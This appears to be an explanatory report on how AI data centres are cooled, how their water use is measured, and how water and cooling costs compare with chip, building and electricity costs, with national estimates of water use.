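# Water use and cooling choices in AI data centres: how much they matter relative to capital and power costs

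## How data centres are cooled and how their water is counted

An AI data centre is a building or campus that houses the computers used to train and run artificial intelligence models. These computers turn almost all the electricity they draw into heat, which a cooling system must carry outdoors while they run. Many data centres do this by evaporating water. Others blow outdoor air over closed coils, which evaporates no water but has usually required more electricity.

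Public interest in data centres' water use has grown quickly. In *Estimating data center water use*, a review of 31 earlier studies, Masanet (2026) counted about 8,000 English-language news stories mentioning data centres and water in 2021 and more than 50,000 in the first half of 2026. US authorities have introduced more than 120 local, state and federal policies on the subject since January 2025. Operators pay for water, cooling equipment and the electricity used for cooling, as well as for chips, buildings and the power the chips draw. Comparing these costs requires a little physics and a few terms that news reports and some studies use loosely.

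### The path of the heat

In most large data centres, heat passes through three circuits of air or liquid, called loops. The first runs through the racks, the cabinets that hold the servers, and carries heat away from the chips. It uses either air moved by fans or liquid moved by pumps.

The warm coolant then reaches a heat exchanger, where its heat passes through a metal wall into the facility liquid. This liquid, usually water or water with antifreeze, circulates through the building in a separate loop. In many data centres, a chiller cools it before it returns to the heat exchanger. A chiller is an electric refrigeration machine whose compressor moves heat from a cold side to a hot side, as in a household refrigerator. It can therefore make the facility liquid colder than outdoor equipment alone could.

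The third loop collects the heat from the chiller's hot side and releases it outdoors, often through a cooling tower. Warm water enters at the top of the tower and falls as a spray through a rising stream of outdoor air. Part of the water evaporates, and the rest collects at the bottom, now cooler, and flows back to the chiller. The operator tops up the tower with fresh water, known as make-up water.

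Some designs leave out the chiller. If the servers can work with warm liquid, outdoor equipment can often cool it enough without refrigeration. In Masanet's example, a rack accepts liquid at 45 °C and the heat exchange needs a margin of 5 °C, so a simple air-blown cooler would suffice until the outdoor air reached 40 °C. Running with the chillers off when the weather allows is called free cooling because it saves the chillers' electricity. If a cooling tower does the cooling instead, it still evaporates water.

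Evaporation is popular because it can cool water further than plain air can. Blowing air over a coil can cool the liquid inside nearly to the temperature of the air, but no lower. Evaporating water can cool it nearly to the wet-bulb temperature, which is the reading of a thermometer wrapped in a wet cloth. The drier the air, the further the wet-bulb temperature is below the air temperature. The computing centre of the National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), a US government laboratory, relies on evaporation and has no mechanical refrigeration, according to NLR's *Warm Water Liquid Cooling*. The centre's designers assumed a wet-bulb temperature of 16 °C, and on the hottest day of the year the cooling towers still supply water at 24 °C, which is cool enough for the computers.

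### Two separate choices

A designer has to decide how heat leaves the chip and how it leaves the building. Public discussion often conflates the two decisions, which causes most of the confusion about "waterless" cooling.

At the chip, the traditional method is air. Cold-plate cooling, also called direct-to-chip cooling, pumps liquid through metal plates fixed to the hottest chips, and often leaves air to cool the remaining parts of the server. Immersion cooling submerges whole servers in a tank of liquid that does not conduct electricity. In single-phase immersion the liquid stays liquid and a pump circulates it through a heat exchanger. In two-phase immersion it boils on the hot chips, and the vapour rises to a cold coil at the top of the tank, condenses and drips back. (How well immersion performs in practice is a question for the trials.)

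The main options for releasing a data centre's heat outdoors are evaporative cooling, usually in a tower, and dry cooling, in which fans blow outdoor air over a closed coil. A hybrid adds a water spray to a dry cooler. On hot days the spray cools the incoming air before it reaches the coil, and for the rest of the year the cooler runs dry. Like a dry cooler, an air-cooled chiller uses no water; it is a refrigeration machine that releases its heat directly into the outdoor air. Some air-cooled halls do without most of this equipment and draw in filtered outdoor air, sometimes wetting it first to cool it.

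Almost any method at the chip can go with almost any method outdoors:

| How heat leaves the chip | How heat leaves the building | Does water evaporate on site? |
|---|---|---|
| Air | Chiller and cooling tower | Yes |
| Air | Air-cooled chiller | No, apart from humidifying the hall |
| Cold plate or immersion | Cooling tower, with or without a chiller | Yes |
| Cold plate or immersion | Dry cooler with a water spray | On hot days |
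| Cold plate or immersion | Dry cooler or air-cooled chiller | No, apart from humidifying the hall |

A data centre with a "closed loop" at the rack can therefore still evaporate water outdoors. The liquid in a cold-plate system circulates in sealed pipes and doesn't evaporate, but its heat still has to be removed. A presentation by Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2020), which runs some of the largest US government supercomputers, covers three generations of machine. Titan, from 2012, needed water at 5.5 °C and used chillers all the time. Summit, from 2018, accepted water at 21 °C and needed chillers for about 20% of the year. The laboratory designed Frontier, the next machine, to put more than 95% of its heat into liquid supplied at 30 °C. This design almost eliminated the need for chillers, but the plan for Frontier's outdoor cooling was still "~100% Evaporative".

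*An inside look at the Abilene AI data center* (2025), by the site's developer, Crusoe, describes a liquid cooling system at the AI campus in Abilene, Texas, that consumes no water to reject heat, because its closed facility loop ends in air-cooled chillers. Crusoe says operators seldom use such a system at this scale because it costs more to own and maintain. Microsoft has also had a design since August 2024 that cools chips with liquid and evaporates no water, though restrooms and kitchens still need some.

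Outdoor cooling equipment can also be called "closed" and still consume water. In a closed-circuit cooling tower, the liquid carrying the heat stays inside a coil, which protects it from dirt and scale, while a separate supply of water sprays over the outside of the coil and evaporates. Anyone told that a site has a closed loop therefore still needs to know how the loop releases its heat outdoors.

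### How much water evaporation takes

A cooling tower that removes only the computers' heat, and removes all of it by evaporation, evaporates about 1.5 litres of water for every kilowatt-hour (kWh) the computers use. One kWh of electricity becomes 3.6 megajoules (MJ) of heat, and evaporating a kilogram of water absorbs about 2.4 MJ, so each kWh evaporates 3.6 ÷ 2.4 = 1.5 kilograms, or 1.5 litres. The formula used in *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (Zhang, Masanet and Wang, 2026) gives 2.43 MJ per kilogram when air leaves the tower at 30 °C, and this value hardly changes over the relevant temperatures.

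Real towers may evaporate more or less water than this benchmark. A chiller raises the figure because the electricity that drives its compressor also becomes heat that the tower must remove. The US Federal Energy Management Program's *Cooling Water Efficiency Opportunities for Federal Data Centers* puts the compressor's share at up to 20% of the tower's total heat load. At that upper limit, the tower removes 1.25 kWh of heat for each kWh used by the computers, and evaporates about 1.9 litres of water in doing so.

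The share of heat removed by evaporation also depends on the weather. In cold weather, part of the heat warms the passing air without evaporating any water, as in a dry cooler. Zhang and colleagues assume that the spray is off at or below 0 °C, to prevent ice. In hot, dry weather, air can enter the tower warmer than it leaves. The water has then cooled the air as well as the computers, so evaporation accounts for more than 100% of the heat the tower was meant to remove.

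A further amount drains away as liquid. Evaporation leaves dissolved minerals behind, and if they built up they would coat the equipment with scale. Operators therefore drain some of the circulating water and replace it, a practice called blowdown. How much they must drain depends on the "cycles of concentration", the ratio of minerals in the circulating water to minerals in the fresh supply:

blowdown = evaporation ÷ (cycles − 1)

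A tower that evaporates 1.5 litres at two cycles drains another 1.5 litres, so it takes in 3.0. It takes in 2.25 litres at three cycles, 1.8 at six, and about 1.7 at the nine cycles used in the model by Zhang and colleagues. The Federal Energy Management Program reports that two to four cycles are common and that going from three to six cuts intake by 20%, which agrees with the formula. Droplets that the air stream carries off add very little. The model sets them at 0.01% of the circulating water, which is less than 0.01 litres per kWh if the water warms by 10 °C per circuit.

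Cleaner supply water allows more cycles, which can save a lot of water. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, better treatment of the recycled waste water that cools the Trinity supercomputer raised the number of cycles to six in 2019, and daily water use fell from 88,000 US gallons to 50,000 (about 333,000 to 189,000 litres). If the machine's heat stayed the same, the formula implies that the tower previously ran at just under two cycles.

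Together, these effects make water use vary widely. Zhang and colleagues simulated closed-circuit towers with liquid-cooled racks in 57 cities. Counting both evaporation and blowdown, they found water use of 0.38 to 2.63 litres per kWh of computing. The highest values were in hot, dry places and the lowest in cold climates, where the towers run without evaporating water for part of the year. Choosing a design for a given climate also means weighing water use against electricity use.

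### Withdrawal and consumption

"Water use" can mean either withdrawal or consumption. Withdrawal is all the water taken from a source, including any that is later returned. A site on a public supply causes slightly more withdrawal than its meter records, because pipes leak on the way. Consumption is the part that does not return, mostly because it has evaporated. Blowdown that flows through a sewer to a treatment works therefore counts as withdrawal but not as consumption. Specialists do not all follow this rule. The model by Zhang and colleagues adds blowdown to consumption, while Masanet subtracts it as a discharge.

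*How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?* (Cooley and Shimabuku, 2026), a brief from the Pacific Institute, a water research organisation, compiles figures for 36 sites that reported both withdrawal and consumption. The median site consumed 74% of the water it withdrew, about the same share as a cooling tower at four cycles, but individual sites ranged from 10% to 94%. In the extreme case, once-through cooling, a site pumps in river or sea water, warms it and returns all of it, so it withdraws an enormous amount but consumes none on site.

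### PUE and WUE

The industry tracks efficiency with two ratios, both of which divide by the electricity used by the computing equipment alone. The power this equipment draws, excluding cooling and losses in the power supply, is called the IT load.

Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a site's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses, so the ideal is 1.0. In a small hall where that equipment draws a steady 1 megawatt (MW), it uses 8.76 million kWh a year. If the whole site, including cooling, lighting and electrical losses, uses 10.5 million kWh, its PUE is 1.2, meaning that everything else uses 0.2 kWh for every kWh of computing.

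PUE can rise when a data centre switches from air to liquid cooling, even if the site's total electricity use falls. The strictest version of the metric measures IT electricity where it enters the equipment, so electricity for the fans inside servers counts as computing. In a hypothetical site, the servers draw 100 kWh, including 10 kWh for their fans, and everything else draws 20 kWh, giving a PUE of 1.20. Replacing the fans with cold plates, whose pumps are outside the servers and need 2 kWh, cuts total electricity from 120 to 112 kWh. The PUE still rises to 1.24, because the electricity counted as computing falls to 90 kWh.

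Water usage effectiveness (WUE) is the number of litres of water used on site per kWh of IT electricity. If the same hall takes in 17.5 million litres a year and 74% of it evaporates, its WUE is 2.0 litres per kWh based on water taken in, or about 1.5 based on water consumed. Both figures are called WUE. The Green Grid, the industry group that introduced the metric in 2011, referred only to "annual site water usage". A 2022 international standard has separate categories, including one that counts only intake and another that subtracts water sent elsewhere for certain kinds of reuse. Masanet found that none of the 31 studies stated which category its values belonged to. WUE also doesn't distinguish drinking water from treated waste water, as the white paper *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency for the top twenty global data center operators* points out.

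### Water beyond the site

WUE in its usual form covers direct water, the water used at the data centre. Indirect water is the water used to generate the electricity the data centre buys. Much of it evaporates in the cooling towers of coal, gas and nuclear plants, or from reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams. The two add up as follows:

total water = IT electricity × WUE + IT electricity × PUE × water per kWh generated

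PUE appears in the second term because the power station supplies the whole site, including cooling. If generating the electricity for the hall in the example consumed 2 litres of water per kWh, the hall's indirect consumption would be about 21 million litres a year, compared with 13 million on site. A cooling system that saves water at the data centre but needs more electricity reduces the first term and increases the second.

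The distinction between withdrawal and consumption matters even more at the power station. In the literature that Masanet compares, consumption ranges from zero to just under 5 litres per kWh across fuels and types of plant cooling, while withdrawal ranges from zero to more than 200, because some plants pass large volumes of water through once and return it. An estimate that adds direct consumption to indirect withdrawal therefore mixes two different measures.

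Making the chips and other equipment also takes water. Masanet counts this separately as embodied water, whereas Cooley and Shimabuku include it in the indirect total. Only five of the 31 studies in Masanet's review quantify it, so most published totals cover only the water used on site and to generate electricity.

### Filling a closed loop

A closed loop still needs water once, when the operator first fills the pipes. WUE leaves this out, and so did all 31 studies. Masanet estimated it for a data centre with 100 MW of IT capacity. Cooling engineers measure capacity in tons, an old unit equal to about 3.5 kilowatts of heat removal, so 1 MW of heat needs 284 tons. With a safety margin of 20%, the site needs roughly 34,000 tons. A rule of thumb for chilled-water systems is 3 to 10 US gallons of water per ton. Masanet arrives at 468,000 to 1.5 million litres, as much as three to eight American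 homes use indoors in a year. (Multiplying out the rounded inputs gives slightly less, 0.39 to 1.3 million litres.)

Cooling 100 MW of computing at full load with a cooling tower would evaporate about 150,000 litres of water an hour, so the first filling equals between three and ten hours of evaporation.

Actual systems hold water volumes of the same order of magnitude, though some hold much more. Frontier's cooling plant contains about 85,000 gallons (322,000 litres) and can serve 40 MW of computing, according to the Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility. This is about 8,000 litres per MW, in the middle of Masanet's range. At Abilene, Crusoe gives an initial fill of 1 million gallons (3.8 million litres) for each of eight buildings, and expects maintenance to need about 12,625 gallons per building a year. *The Facts About Project Jupiter’s Water Usage* (Robin, 2026), written for the cloud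 company Oracle, gives about 2.5 million gallons (9.5 million litres) for each of four buildings on a campus in New Mexico, with top-ups of at most 1,000 gallons a year. The Abilene and Jupiter figures come from the companies themselves, and Jupiter's are plans. By comparison, a 100 MW cooling tower at full load would take about a day to evaporate as much water as the initial fill for one Abilene building, and under three days for one Jupiter building.

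## Cost models: what chips, electricity, cooling and water each cost

Comparing the costs of water, cooling and chips requires prices for all three at the same site. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, publishes a cost model of a typical US data centre with 1 gigawatt (GW) of computing equipment, owned and run by a hyperscaler (one of the largest cloud and internet companies). Epoch puts the yearly cost at $8.5 million per megawatt, or $8.5 billion for the whole campus, which we call the one-gigawatt example.

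### How the model adds up chips, buildings and bills

A data centre pays for electricity, staff and water every year, but it buys chips and buildings only once in many years. To add the two kinds of cost, Epoch converts each purchase into an annualised cost. It multiplies the purchase price by a capital recovery factor, which is the level yearly payment that would repay one dollar, with a return on the money, over the life of the asset:

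factor = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

Here r is the yearly cost of capital and n is the life in years. Epoch's factor is 0.24 for servers and networking and 0.13 for buildings, so $1 million of servers costs $240,000 a year and $1 million of building costs $130,000. Servers have the higher factor because they need replacing sooner. At an assumed 9% cost of capital, which roughly reproduces Epoch's results, the factors correspond to lives of about five and a half years for servers and networking and 14 years for buildings. Land doesn't wear out, so its yearly cost in the model is only the return that the money could have earned elsewhere.

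The purchase prices come from Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its database of large AI data centres, which uses $38 billion per GW of IT capacity. Servers and networking take $26 billion of this. The other $12 billion pays for buildings, land and utility works such as substations. Multiplying these sums by the two factors and adding the electricity bill gives $8.4 billion a year, very close to the published total, so the main shares are easy to reconstruct:

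| Item | Purchase price | Cost per year | Share of $8.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and networking | $26 billion | $6.2 billion | 73% |
| Buildings, land, utility works | $12 billion | $1.6 billion | 18% |
| Electricity | – | $0.59 billion | 7% |
| Everything else, including maintenance, staff, taxes and water | – | about $0.1 billion | about 1% |

The last row is $8.5 billion minus the other rows, and it is only approximate. Rounding the server price to the nearest billion can alone change the yearly total by about $0.1 billion. The table also applies the building factor to land, although the model treats land separately.

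Epoch adapted its model from an earlier one by Amelia Michael, which put the cost of a 100 MW site at $10.8 million per MW a year. The new version scales up the site, updates some prices and assumes a newer server, Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. This rack holds 72 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. The changes lowered the estimated yearly cost by $2.3 million per MW, about four times the site's yearly electricity cost per MW.

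### Electricity

Epoch assumes that the computing equipment in the one-gigawatt example draws an average of 71% of its 1 GW maximum, the mean of four published estimates. That comes to 6.2 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. Epoch sets the site's PUE at 1.14, so cooling, lighting and electrical losses raise the total to 7.1 TWh. The price is 8.34 cents per kWh, an average of 2024 state industrial prices weighted by the number of data-centre projects in each state. Electricity therefore costs about $590 million a year, or 7% of the yearly cost.

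Electricity can be the largest operating cost of a data centre and still be only 7% of the total cost, because operating costs exclude the chips. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (2026), a study of ways to power such sites in the US, describes electricity as the primary operating cost. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) puts the operating costs of an NVL72 rack at $190,000 a year, of which electricity is $105,000, or 55%. But the rack and its share of the building cost $4.5 million to buy. Multiplying that price by annual factors of 0.13 to 0.24, to spread it over the life of the equipment and building, adds roughly $600,000 to $1.1 million a year, so electricity is between 8% and 14% of the total.

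The electricity bill depends more on the price of power than on any other input. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (Investing.com, 2025) reports an estimate by the investment research firm Bernstein of $1.3 billion a year for a gigawatt-scale site. Bernstein uses a price of 15 cents per kWh, nearly twice Epoch's, and its estimate implies that the site draws a full gigawatt every hour of the year. Changing only the price in the one-gigawatt example to Bernstein's raises the electricity bill to $1.06 billion, or about 12% of the new, higher total.

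Average use is also uncertain. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026), an update for Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, assumes that AI servers run at 80% of their computing capability while training models. For servers answering users' requests, its main case for 2030 assumes only 20%. Power draw doesn't fall in proportion, because idle servers in that case still draw about 20% of their rated maximum. Still, a campus that mostly serves users might draw well under 71% of its capacity. If the average fell to 50%, electricity would cost about $420 million. The chips would cost the same, so electricity's share of the total would drop to 5%.

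The PUE of 1.14 comes from an earlier report by the same laboratory, the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*. The laboratory simulated different kinds of site and cooling system using weather records from 965 US stations, with 50 sets of operating conditions sampled for each combination. Industry experts then reviewed the results, and the laboratory adjusted them to match the range that companies report. For liquid-cooled AI servers, the simulations assume a cooling class that allows water at up to 45 °C, which keeps the need for chillers low. They also assume that every system runs as designed, which the report warns is rarely true. For example, air-conditioning units in the same hall can end up "fighting" each other, some adding moisture while others remove it.

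Reported values range from below 1.14 to well above it. Google averaged 1.09 across its data centres in 2025, according to Epoch AI, while the Uptime Institute, an industry body, found an average of 1.44 at sites of 30 MW or more. At 1.44, electricity for the one-gigawatt example would cost about $750 million instead of $590 million.

### Water

If the campus takes in 1 litre of water for every kWh of computing, it needs 6.2 billion litres (1.64 billion US gallons) a year. At roughly $5 per thousand gallons, the water would cost about $8 million a year.

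Epoch uses the average water price that commercial customers pay, as reported by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). EPA's *Data and Information Used by WaterSense* lists the agency's most recent figures, which are for 2023. Commercial water cost $5.56 per thousand gallons and wastewater disposal cost $6.86, for a combined $12.42. At $5.56, the yearly water bill is $9 million, about 0.1% of the cost of the campus. Each kWh of computing needs 9.5 cents' worth of electricity and 0.15 cents' worth of water.

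One litre per kWh is fairly high as an average but low for some sites. The laboratory's 2024 report, which is also the source of Epoch's water-use figure, simulates a median consumption of 0.32 litres per kWh at hyperscale sites. It projects that the average for all US data centres will reach 0.45 to 0.48 litres as liquid-cooled AI servers spread. Zhang and colleagues simulate cooling towers that take in up to 2.63 litres per kWh. Water companies charge for intake, so calculating the bill from consumption understates it. If the site consumed 1 litre per kWh and that was 74% of its intake, the median share in the Pacific Institute's data, the bill would be $12 million instead of $9 million.

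How much would it take for water to become a large cost?

| Water taken in per kWh of computing | Price per 1,000 gallons | Yearly bill | Share of $8.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 litre | $5.56 (water only) | $9 million | 0.1% |
| 1 litre | $12.42 (water and waste water) | $20 million | 0.2% |
| 1 litre | $55.60 (water only, tenfold) | $91 million | 1.1% |
| 2.63 litres | $12.42 | $54 million | 0.6% |
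| 2.63 litres | $124.20 (tenfold) | $537 million | 6.3% |

The rows at $12.42 overstate the cost of disposal because they include a sewage charge on every litre, even the water that evaporates. Even so, the water bill comes near the electricity bill only at the simulated site that uses the most water, and only at ten times the current water price. At 1 litre of water per kWh, the two bills would be equal only if water cost about $360 per thousand gallons, 65 times the average commercial price.

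A hyperscaler therefore saves very little money by using less water, unless doing so also helps it in some other way. The water price at which those savings would cover the cost of the extra electricity needs a separate calculation, because it depends on how much electricity each litre of water used saves.

### Cooling equipment and its electricity

Cooling costs more than the water it evaporates. Estimates of the equipment's price vary widely, mainly because they include different components. Bernstein attributes about 4% of the $35 billion cost of a one-gigawatt data centre to thermal management, which covers air and liquid cooling. This is $1.4 billion, or about $180 million a year when annualised with Epoch's factor for buildings.

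The per-rack estimate in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* is higher, at $380,000 of $4.5 million, or 8%, for "liquid cooling and other HVAC" (heating, ventilation and air conditioning). *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026), which compares orbiting data centres with those on the ground, counts 8,000 racks of 120 kilowatts (kW) to a gigawatt. Multiplying the per-rack figures by 8,000 gives about $3 billion for cooling and $36 billion for the whole campus, close to Epoch's total of $38 billion.

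The same study of space-based computing gives a much larger figure for cooling, at $5–10 billion out of $35–60 billion.

| Estimate | Purchase price of cooling for 1 GW | Cost per year at a factor of 0.13 | Share of $8.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* | $1.4 billion | $180 million | 2% |
| *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* | $3.0 billion | $400 million | 5% |
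| *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* | $5–10 billion | $650 million to $1.3 billion | 8–15% |

The highest estimate is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. Its stated sources are Epoch and Nvidia, but Epoch allows only $12 billion for all construction, including buildings, land and substations. In Bernstein's breakdown, mechanical and electrical systems take close to a third of spending, or just under $12 billion. That has to cover generators and turbines (about 6% of total spending), transformers (5%) and the battery systems that bridge a power cut (4%), as well as cooling. A $10 billion cooling system would leave less than $2 billion for the rest. A cooling cost of $180 million to $400 million a year is more plausible.

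GPUs account for 39% of spending in Bernstein's analysis. Nvidia's gross profit on them is about 29% of spending, roughly seven times the price of all the cooling equipment.

Every data centre needs cooling, so the relevant cost for a designer is the difference between systems. As a rough guide, Epoch's building costs include a 7–10% premium for liquid cooling, a figure from the construction consultancy Turner & Townsend. If the premium applied to the full $12 billion, it would account for $0.8–1.1 billion of that total, or $100–140 million a year. The true amount is smaller because land and substations cost the same however the chips are cooled. Racks as dense as the NVL72 are hard to cool without bringing liquid to the chip, so many AI sites now have little choice about paying the premium.

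The electricity for cooling adds less to the cost than the equipment does. At a PUE of 1.14, the overhead (everything other than computing) uses 0.87 TWh a year, which costs $73 million. This is an upper bound for cooling, since it also includes lighting and electrical losses. The laboratory's simulations assume that backup power systems at AI sites pass on 90–99% of the electricity they receive. At 95%, their losses would make up more than a third of the overhead, leaving at most $45 million for cooling. At a poorly run site with a PUE of 1.44, the overhead would cost about $230 million.

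Cooling costs about $260–480 million a year, or 3–6% of the cost of the campus. This includes $180–400 million for equipment, up to $73 million for electricity and $9 million for water.

### Why the price of a gigawatt varies

Published prices for a gigawatt of AI data centre range from about $30 billion to $60 billion, partly because the gigawatt can refer to different things. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gave $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, of which $30 billion was IT hardware. Epoch's current figure is $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, which also covers the switches and management machines outside the servers. According to Epoch AI, a site needs 1.14 GW of IT power for every gigawatt of server power. (The match with the PUE of 1.14 is a coincidence.) Dividing $44 billion by 1.14 gives $38.6 billion, so the change of unit accounts for nearly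 all of the apparent fall in price. Measured against the power of the whole site, including cooling, both figures come to about $30 billion per GW.

Bernstein's $35 billion is probably also for a gigawatt of total site power. At its price of $5.9 million per rack, that is about 5,900 racks per gigawatt, or 169 kW each. A rack of this type draws only about 120 kW, and cooling, networking and losses would account for the rest. If so, a campus with a full gigawatt of IT capacity would need 1.2 to 1.4 times as much of everything, and Bernstein's cooling equipment would cost about $220–255 million a year instead of $180 million, which is still within the plausible range.

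Bernstein believes Nvidia's own figure, $50–60 billion per GW, is higher because the company is looking ahead to future generations of chips, which will cost more per rack and per gigawatt. If so, chips will make up an even larger share of the total cost than they do now.

### How long the chips last

The lifespan of the chips affects the yearly cost more than anything connected with cooling. According to Epoch AI, the one-gigawatt example would cost about $13 billion a year if the computing equipment lasted three years and about $7 billion if it lasted seven. The electricity bill stays the same, so its share of the yearly cost ranges from 4.5% to 8.4%, while the share for water, at $5.56 per thousand gallons, stays close to 0.1%.

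The evidence supports the middle of this range. Smith and colleagues assume five years in their main case and test values from four to 5.5 years. At a 9% cost of capital, assuming four years instead of five adds about $1.3 billion a year, around three times the highest plausible cooling bill.

Shortening the life implied by Epoch's factor by even three months would add about $240 million a year, nearly as much as the lower estimate for all cooling. A cooling system that damaged chips, or made them slower to repair, could therefore easily cost more than it saved in water and electricity. Cost models don't show whether any of the alternatives has either effect, so that has to be checked in service records.

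### What an average site leaves out

Epoch's model gives rough estimates for a typical site at average US prices. Chips cost about ten times as much as electricity, and electricity costs tens of times as much as water. The uncertainties in lifetime, power price and PUE are each far too small to reverse that order. The model is not precise enough to determine whether cooling equipment takes 2% or 5% of the total, or what a particular campus would cost. Epoch warns that actual costs may differ substantially with location, design, procurement terms and server configuration. Large buyers negotiate chip prices in private, and a discount of a few per cent on $26 billion of hardware would save as much as a cooling system costs.

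GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* compares the modelled costs of a 100 MW data centre in the US and one in the United Arab Emirates. GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, calls its estimates provisional because public data are sparse. The total costs came out similar, even though GovAI lists a "more hospitable natural environment" among the advantages of the US. This is weak evidence about cooling, since other costs differed too, but it is consistent with the view that even a desert climate doesn't decide the cost of a data centre.

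Average prices are least useful for estimating the cost of water. In a town whose treatment works has no spare capacity in August, a data centre company may have to pay for new pipes and wells, or wait for them. A national average of $5.56 per thousand gallons reflects neither the construction cost nor the cost of delay. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that a one-year delay would cost a 100 MW US site more than $500 million over its life.

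The model has a similar gap for electricity, since it assumes that the campus can buy all the power it wants from the grid at 8.34 cents. Ostrovsky (2026) observes in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that AI companies have run short of grid connections, while energy itself has remained cheap relative to hardware. When a company can't get a larger connection, cooling adds to its power bill and also leaves less electricity for computing.

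### Cooling on a fixed grid connection

The computing capacity a grid connection can support is its size divided by the site's PUE. For example, a campus with a 1.14 GW connection and a constant PUE of 1.14 can run 1 GW of computing. If better cooling cuts the PUE to 1.08, the same connection supports 1.14 ÷ 1.08 = 1.056 GW, which is 56 MW, or 5.6%, more.

A data centre's PUE changes with the weather, and its grid connection has to be large enough for the hour when the site draws the most power, usually on a hot afternoon when the chillers are working hardest. Epoch therefore uses a separate figure, peak PUE, which is the power capacity of the whole site divided by that of its IT equipment. Unless it has better evidence, Epoch sets this figure at 1.2 if the owner is a hyperscaler and at 1.4 if it is any other company. At a peak PUE of 1.2, a hyperscaler whose PUE averages 1.14 over the year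 would need a 1.2 GW connection for 1 GW of IT equipment.

A cooling design can reduce a site's average electricity use over the year without freeing any capacity for more chips. Switching off the chillers all winter lowers the electricity bill, but if they still run at full power in July, the grid connection supports no more chips than before.

Evaporation helps in hot weather, when cooling needs the most power. Air-cooled chillers lose efficiency as the air around them heats up, while a cooling tower can still cool water towards the wet-bulb temperature. Epoch AI notes that air-cooled and water-cooled chillers can differ in efficiency by up to a factor of two. Suppose a site has a peak PUE of 1.4, of which air-cooled chillers account for 0.2. Halving the chillers' power would lower the peak PUE to 1.3, and a 1.4 GW grid connection could then run 1.077 GW of computing instead of 1 GW. For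 a company short of grid capacity, the extra 77 MW may be a much better reason to evaporate water than the saving on its electricity bill.

The gain from the extra 56 MW of capacity is the margin, or what customers pay beyond the cost of supplying the computing. Multiplying 56 MW by the campus's yearly cost of $8.5 million per MW gives about $470 million, but not all of this is gain, because the company still has to buy the chips and build the halls for them, which costs about $430 million a year at Epoch's factors.

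With a margin of 20% over full cost, the additional 56 MW would earn about $94 million a year. The same improvement in PUE without any expansion would save $31 million in electricity, if the yearly average fell by as much as the peak. The freed capacity is therefore worth about three times the electricity saving in this example, and that ratio is proportional to the margin. A company with no use for more chips, or no money to buy them, would get only the electricity saving.

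Margins could be much higher than 20%. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* estimates that an AI data centre rented out at on-demand prices pays back its purchase price in about a year, though with a considerable margin for error. The extra 56 MW would hold about 440 racks. If each rack earned back its $4.5 million cost every year, together they would bring in $2 billion a year after operating costs, compared with capital costs of $430 million. That is a ceiling, because the company would have to rent out every chip at the on-demand price all year, and keep doing so as newer chips arrive.

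Other sources of power also limit how much a company should pay to free up capacity with better cooling. A company that can't get more power from the grid can generate its own, usually with gas turbines. Ostrovsky cites xAI, which used turbines to bring a 140 MW data centre online in 122 days. According to Epoch, on-site generation would probably raise the cost of a facility. But where it is legal and turbines are available, no company should pay more for cooling that frees 56 MW than it would for 56 MW of turbines and their fuel.

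## National and global estimates of data-centre water use

A data centre can use a lot of water even if its water bill is small. Nobody meters the whole industry's water use, and many operators publish no figures for individual sites, so researchers estimate national and global totals from electricity use. This kind of calculation is called an inventory.

### How an inventory works

An inventory of water use starts with the electricity that computing equipment uses (IT electricity) in each type of data centre. In the US, most of this electricity is used at hyperscale sites and at colocation sites, whose owners rent space, power and cooling to other companies. For each type, direct water use is IT electricity multiplied by water usage effectiveness (WUE), and indirect water use is total electricity multiplied by the water intensity of the grid, in litres per kWh generated.

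Suppose a region's hyperscale sites use 8 TWh of IT electricity a year and its colocation sites use 4 TWh, on a grid that consumes 2 litres of water per kWh. For WUE (water consumed) and PUE, the example uses the 2024 averages for large US operators calculated in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026).

| Type of site | IT electricity | WUE (litres consumed per kWh) | Direct water | PUE | Total electricity | Indirect water |
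|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperscale | 8 TWh | 0.55 | 4.4 billion litres | 1.11 | 8.9 TWh | 17.8 billion litres |
| Colocation | 4 TWh | 0.65 | 2.6 billion litres | 1.35 | 5.4 TWh | 10.8 billion litres |
| Region | 12 TWh | – | 7.0 billion litres | – | 14.3 TWh | 28.6 billion litres |

Power stations account for four fifths of the region's 35.6 billion litre total. If the grid consumed 4.5 litres per kWh instead of 2, indirect water use would rise to 64 billion litres without any change at the data centres. Much of the disagreement between published totals comes from the figure used for the grid's water consumption per kWh.

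### Berkeley Lab's figures for the United States

According to the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, US data centres used 176 TWh of electricity in 2023 and consumed 66 billion litres of water on site (about 17 billion US gallons). Generating their electricity consumed nearly 800 billion litres more (about 210 billion gallons). On-site water consumption had roughly tripled from 21.2 billion litres in 2014, as had electricity use. The share of on-site water consumed by companies' in-house data centres fell from 64% in 2014 to 12% in 2023, when hyperscale and colocation sites accounted for 84%.

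For the indirect figure, the laboratory linked each county to its balancing authority, the organisation that matches electricity supply and demand in that part of the grid. It then used records of electricity trading between these areas, and of water consumption at individual power plants, to estimate the water consumed to generate each kWh. The average for data centres was 4.52 litres per kWh, slightly more than the 4.35 for all US electricity. The method leaves out private contracts between data centres and power producers, as well as electricity generated on site.

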